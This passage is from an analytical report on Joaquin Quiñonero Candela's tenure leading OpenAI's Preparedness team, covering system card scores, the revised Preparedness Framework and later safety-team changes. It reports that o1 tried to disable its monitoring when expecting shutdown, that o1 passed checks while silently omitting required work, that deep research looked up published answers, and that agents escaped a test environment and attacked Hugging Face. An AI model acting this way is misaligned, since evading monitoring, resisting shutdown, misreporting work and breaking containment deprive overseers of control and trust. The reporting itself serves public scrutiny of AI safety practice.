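To measure persuasion, the team took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Human raters read each post with a reply from either o1 or a Reddit user and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. A typical o1 reply was more persuasive than a human one roughly 80% to 90% of the time. OpenAI rated persuasion Medium because o1 did not reach the clearly superhuman level, which OpenAI defined as above 95%. But testing single written replies is a poor way to detect the High level, because influence over a whole country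 also depends on reach and repetition.

o1 scored Low in the autonomy tests, where it fixed 41% of a set of real software problems. On harder tasks, such as setting up a server to run another AI model, it occasionally passed the automatic check. Staff read those attempts and found that o1 had silently left out major parts of the job, in several cases by using an easier model than the one specified.

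A model's overall score is its highest in any category, so o1 was rated Medium and OpenAI could release it. The SAG gave o1 the same scores after safeguards as before, "to err on the side of caution", but this did not affect its eligibility for release. The team had tested a near-final version of o1, not the one released on 5 December. OpenAI (2024) said on the card's web page that the later changes were small improvements in formatting and following instructions, and that the earlier results still applied.

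In one test described in the card, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave o1 a goal, told it to pursue that goal strongly, and let it discover that its developers wanted something else. When o1 was led to expect that it would be shut down, it tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of runs. Apollo thought o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it was not yet capable enough at acting on its own. OpenAI published the result, but it did not count toward the four scores, and OpenAI's explanation of the autonomy score relies on the coding and resource-acquisition tests.

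### Deep research and its late system card

The scores rose within three months. The table combines the o1 results with those in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025) and *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Deep research is an agent that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report.

| Category | o1 | o3-mini | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Medium |
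| CBRN | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | Medium |

Deep research was the first OpenAI model to score Medium in cybersecurity. It solved 70% of the professional hacking challenges with web access and 47% without. But the team found that it had often looked up published solutions. Once they excluded those attempts, web access made no significant difference. Even without web access, it did far better than o1.

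In the biology section, OpenAI warned that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Models able to do so would be rated High, and OpenAI expected models to reach that level soon.

OpenAI published this card on 25 February 2025, weeks after it had released deep research to Pro subscribers. In April, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* criticized the company for the delay, since it had committed at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publishing such results. OpenAI said it had completed its Preparedness tests and internal reviews before the launch, and used the following weeks for more testing before a wider release. If so, it did not break the release rule, but early users and outside experts could not check the scores during those weeks. That February, OpenAI's *Paris summit update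 on voluntary commitments* (2025) also cited the rule and the Preparedness team as evidence of the company's risk management.

In the card, OpenAI also said it was reconsidering its approach to testing persuasion, because real influence depends on how content is personalised, distributed at scale and shown to people over time. A ranked news feed controls these factors, which Quiñonero Candela knew well from Facebook.

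### Version 2 of the framework

Two months later, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer included persuasion. It is dated 15 April 2025, about three weeks after he left the post. In his profile, he says he "drove the creation" of it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been "really closely involved" in preparing it, which is consistent with his claim but weaker.

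The new version tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be measurable and have a plausible way of causing harm. The harm must be severe, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be harm that people could not already cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three remaining categories are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research, along with the ability to undermine safeguards, the kind of behaviour Apollo had observed in o1.

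OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because it did not fit the criteria and because many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The company would deal with the rest through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. The criteria favour sudden disasters over harm that builds up gradually, such as harm from a news feed. But the 2023 version had described High persuasion as able to "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". A ban on misuse may limit that danger, but a persuasion score can no longer stop a release.

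OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no practical part in the work. The two that remain work as follows:

- **High** means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it.
- **Critical** means that a model creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, and must halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

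Version 2 changed some thresholds. In 2023, a model was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop any new biological or chemical threat. Under version 2, this ability counts only if the threat is highly dangerous. OpenAI also lowered the cybersecurity threshold for Critical from finding serious flaws in all software to finding them in many well-defended critical systems, which partly addresses thezvi's complaint.

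OpenAI also changed its release rule. It no longer repeats the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, a method it now called "flawed". In the deep research tests, the model with safeguards scored zero on the practical stages of the biological threat questions because it refused to answer. That score is little evidence of what a determined user could extract by getting around the refusals, which may be why OpenAI dropped the method. The team must now show that the safeguards work, for example by having experts attack them. This is a better test, but the standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for that.

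Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards for a particular kind of danger if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve less once the same capability is available elsewhere. That is true of a single release, but if several companies reason this way, each can add a little risk that looks negligible beside what the others have added. And if the rival has no safeguards, even very weak ones would make OpenAI "more protective".

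Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was "overall happy" with the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Obsolete. He pointed to the promise to test fine-tuned models, and the texts support his claim. In 2023 OpenAI said it would test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning as a test method only for cases where OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that would let anyone run and retrain it. The list of changes at the end does not mention this. Version 2 still requires tests on a model that almost never refuses, so that the team would not mistake refusal for inability. But extra training, on biology for example, can bring out skills that a model lacks even when it doesn't refuse, and a thief who stole the weights could provide that training.

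OpenAI also weakened its promise of outside checks. In 2023 it said that independent third parties would audit its scores. Under version 2, the company seeks outside testing when it thinks a release warrants testing and suitable testers are available.

### What he could decide

In both versions, the SAG reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. It can accept risks that remain after safeguards and act without consulting the SAG, since the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Only the board can overrule the leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee monitors these decisions.

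Quiñonero Candela writes in his profile that he chaired the SAG and that his team "produced and oversaw every model System Card". In mid-April 2025, OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had led the SAG for two months. Both can be true if he chaired it until about February. In that case he may have chaired the review of o1, but Agarwal had probably taken over by the time OpenAI published the deep research card. OpenAI has not published a list of the chairs with dates, so the only evidence that he chaired the group is his own statement.

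The o1 card suggests that he shared responsibility for it with many others. OpenAI lists him and five others, including Mądry and Weng, under "Safety Leadership". It lists Patwardhan among the model's safety leads and credits 14 other people with the Preparedness tests.

He nevertheless had a stronger position than at Facebook, where product teams could ignore Fairness Flow. OpenAI's rules required his team to test every major new model, and his interviewer in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* described its work as "on the critical path" to releasing products. He could influence which tests the team ran, how it interpreted the results and, as chair, what the SAG recommended, but he could not block a release if Altman wanted to go ahead. None of the three models in the table scored above Medium, so their releases did not test this limit on his authority.

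## Leaving the safety role, and how his record was judged, 2025 to 2026

On 14 April 2025 Quiñonero Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he was an intern. He had joined an OpenAI healthcare team three weeks earlier and was writing code again after 11 years. That puts his departure from Preparedness at about 24 March. OpenAI had not announced the change. The day after his post, Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported in a headline that he had stepped down "abruptly".

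### Two accounts of the exit

Obsolete's evidence was Quiñonero Candela's LinkedIn post, his updated profile and answers from an OpenAI spokesperson. These show when he changed jobs and that he announced the change himself, weeks afterwards. They don't show that the move was sudden for him or for the company, and the article's own text says he left "quietly". Obsolete placed his exit in a run of departures from OpenAI's safety staff, including that of Jan Leike, who had led research on controlling smarter-than-human AI and left in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Quiñonero Candela stayed at the company, and his post contained no complaint.

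He gave his own version that July, in his interview with OpenAI. He said that at the end of 2024 he was "wrapping up" his stint on preparedness and began to think about returning to hands-on work. Altman told him the company needed more leadership and asked if he was interested in a bigger role. Quiñonero Candela asked to be an intern instead. He had been a manager since 2009 and felt more and more like an impostor, sitting in meetings and using jargon about systems he had not built.

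OpenAI's spokesperson said Sandhini Agarwal took over the Safety Advisory Group about five weeks before Quiñonero Candela's internship began. This supports him, because if he had chaired the group until then, he was already giving up part of his job in February. But the handover may have been routine, since the spokesperson also said the group's leaders rotate after one-year terms. Natalie Cone, the OpenAI employee who interviewed him, remembered him as still busy with the Preparedness team that February. Most likely, he handed over his work gradually, with his colleagues' knowledge but without the public knowing.

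His account explains why he wanted to be an intern but not why his time at Preparedness was ending, only about five months after Altman had announced his appointment. He was also speaking as OpenAI's head of recruiting, to an online audience of more than 11,000 people interested in working there, so he was unlikely to air a grievance. He is the only source for the claim that Altman offered him a bigger role. If Altman did, OpenAI probably did not push him out, though he could still have found the job frustrating.

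When he spoke of feeling like an impostor, he was describing 15 years of management. Tejal Patwardhan and the specialists around her also ran much of the testing. Both facts make the remark less worrying for anyone who relied on his judgement of dangerous models.

### The criticisms of spring 2025

Obsolete's report appeared amid other complaints about OpenAI's safety work, and the dates partly show which of them can be linked to Quiñonero Candela, who had just left.

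| When (2025) | Event | His position |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases deep research weeks before its system card | Head of Preparedness |
| About 24 March | His internship begins | Intern |
| Week of 7 April | The *Financial Times* reports shorter safety testing | Intern |
| 14 April | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a system card | Intern |
| 15 April | OpenAI publishes version 2 of the Preparedness Framework | Intern |

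Deep research launched during his tenure, before its card was ready. By his own account his team oversaw the cards, so he shares responsibility for the delay. It is not publicly known who chose to launch without the card.

It is harder to tell whether the *Financial Times* report covers his time in the role. According to Obsolete, the newspaper found that OpenAI had cut the time for testing models from months to days. The report came out about two weeks after he left, but a fall that large is a trend, and some of it may date from his time. OpenAI's spokesperson called such descriptions not "very fair", said its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous", and referred Obsolete to the new framework. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a framework lists the tests a company intends to run, and the complaint was about how long testers got to run them. The spokesperson could have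 settled the matter by giving the number of days spent testing each recent model. Shorter testing is not necessarily worse, since a team that has automated its tests needs less time, but OpenAI did not make that argument to Obsolete.

GPT-4.1 came out three weeks after his move. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card. Obsolete was sceptical, because OpenAI was advertising significant improvements in coding and following instructions over GPT-4o, its flagship multimodal model. OpenAI may have had a point, since a model can beat GPT-4o and still be no more dangerous than o1 or deep research, which the Preparedness team had already tested. But OpenAI decided for itself what counted as "frontier", and without a card outsiders could not check that decision. He had left the post by the release date, though the decision not to publish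 a card may have been made before he left. By the time GPT-4.1 came out, Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the most capable models, without a safety report.

Two anonymous former employees made broader complaints to Obsolete. One said that safety procedures were so "siloed" that "I could never really tell what we had promised". The other called the removal of Aleksander Mądry in July 2024 particularly alarming, because at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This second remark comes closest to a judgement on the job Quiñonero Candela inherited, and suggests that the authority belonged to Mądry personally and might not have passed to his successor. However, it is one person's opinion and does not describe how the successor performed.

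### Intern, recruiter, engineer

The internship lasted about three months. He was still measuring how models behave, but now he worked on tests of how well OpenAI's models answer real healthcare questions. He co-authored HealthBench, a public benchmark for the quality and safety of medical conversations. He told OpenAI that his first code contributions were documentation and that he later restructured many thousands of lines.

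Then Julia, OpenAI's chief people officer, told him over dinner that the company needed a head of recruiting. He offered to suggest some names before he realised she meant him. He started in late June 2025. In his profile, copied by Stackforce, he writes that he doubled the rate of hiring in about six months while keeping standards high, but he gives no figures.

The recruiting job had no formal part in safety decisions, but it gave him a say in the kind of people OpenAI hired. He told the July audience that the company wanted people with "agency and autonomy", and praised a culture in which there was "no sitting around asking for permission". Facebook's lack of bureaucracy had similarly attracted him in 2012. But he also argued that a large company full of independent people needs a culture of both fearlessness and responsibility to hold it together, because "there's no blueprint" for deploying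 such technology responsibly.

In February 2026 he gave up recruiting and joined OpenAI's technical staff. He wrote that he wanted to reconnect with his craft and to think carefully about what meaningful work should look like. He still held that job around spring 2026, when Stackforce copied his profile.

### Preparedness after him

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared the preparedness work, dividing it into areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards, while the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. In December 2025, about nine months after Quiñonero Candela left the role, the company was looking for a new head of Preparedness. Dylan Scandinaro, hired from the rival developer Anthropic, took the post in February 2026, the month Quiñonero Candela left recruiting.

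Scandinaro's tenure was also short. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July 2026 as OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *OpenAI disuelve al equipo que evaluaba los riesgos catastróficos de su IA*, Miranda (2026) wrote that Scandinaro was to concentrate on AI that can improve itself, and connected the team's closure to OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing and to Altman's request that staff cut back on "side missions".

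An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that senior staff each handle one kind of danger, but disagree over whether that still counts as a team. The three areas are also the three categories in version 2 of the framework, so the new structure follows the document whose development Quiñonero Candela says he drove.

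Constantin objected that no single team now had an overview of all three areas. Jain might have one, if she has the time and the staff to compare their results. Facebook had faced the same objection over its work on misinformation. Specialists do need to be close to the systems they test, but dividing them up becomes a problem when a danger falls into more than one area, as the Hugging Face attack arguably did. It was a cyberattack, but the agents carried it out on their own initiative.

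By August 2026, 16 months after version 2 of the framework, OpenAI was rewriting it because a new model, Astra, had come near a critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company had also introduced new monitoring, which increased its computing overhead by about 20%. The rewrite does not prove that version 2 was badly made, because OpenAI wrote that version when its models were much weaker.

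Around the start of October, OpenAI shelved an Astra launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The scores of o1, o3-mini and deep research had not required Quiñonero Candela to make such a choice.

That same week David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. Bloomberg described his job more loosely, as leading transparency work on the safety team. Robinson had joined well before Quiñonero Candela and was at OpenAI throughout the latter's time at Preparedness, so his criticism covers those months and many others.

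Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes too little care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

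Robinson thought another industry had a blueprint, whereas Quiñonero Candela had told the recruiting audience 15 months earlier that there was none. Each has a point. Nuclear engineers understand the physics of a reactor far better than anyone understands the inside of a large model, so their technical rules will not carry over unchanged. Their organisational habits might, since a company can require a backup safeguard even if it does not fully understand the model.

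### Who connected the two jobs

Robinson's argument, as these articles quote it, is about OpenAI's methods and culture and does not mention Quiñonero Candela. The criticism in 2025 was also largely about OpenAI rather than him. Obsolete's long, critical report covers the careers of several people who had led safety work at OpenAI, but it does not mention Facebook. It introduces Quiñonero Candela as the person who took over Preparedness in July 2024. Its author reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose members often write about AI risk, and the forum's automated summary treated his exit as part of a pattern of turnover and secrecy at OpenAI. Neither page mentions Hao's investigation.

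OpenAI cites his Facebook work as a qualification in the biography on its page for the July 2025 talk, *Virtual Event*. The biography says that he "led the technical strategy for Responsible AI at Facebook" and founded and expanded AML, and lists these alongside his research posts, his seat on the Spanish government's AI advisory board and his fellowship at Harvard. It doesn't mention what the Responsible AI team was or wasn't allowed to work on, which is normal for a speaker's biography. It shows how OpenAI presented his record, but not how the company weighed it when it hired him.

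Cone made the most direct link in the interview itself, calling AI fairness "a common thread" in his career that extended to his job as head of Preparedness. He did not take up the idea, and replied that Preparedness "was not on my bingo card". When he summarized his ten years at Facebook, he talked about building the applied machine learning team and did not mention Responsible AI.

He does describe that work in the Facebook entry of his profile, where he writes that making AI more trustworthy is "no zero-sum game", because it almost always results in a better product "both for people and for the business". Facebook's own task force on polarisation had found otherwise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows for conflict between the interests of people and the business, since it contains rules for stopping a release that the business wants. A face detector that works on more faces is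 a better detector, and his claim may hold for most fairness problems, but it is a poor guide to cases in which a company has to give something up.

In the interview, Quiñonero Candela also recalled a machine learning conference he attended in 2018 or 2019, when he was working on responsible AI at Facebook. The cellist Yo-Yo Ma was asked there what it would take for him to trust an AI, and said he would need to know who had built it and what their intentions and values were. Quiñonero Candela said the answer had stayed with him, and that anyone who wants beneficial AI should focus on the humans. By that standard, his years at Facebook were relevant to his work at OpenAI. Cone could have asked about them, but she went on to ask about a typical day in recruiting.

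No one in these sources considers whether what happened at Facebook made him more or less fit to run Preparedness. The sources come from his employer, from him and from one journalist, so someone may have discussed the question elsewhere, such as in a book, on a forum or in the Spanish press. But it is missing from the detailed critical report on his exit and from the long public interview about his career that followed, where a reader might have expected it.
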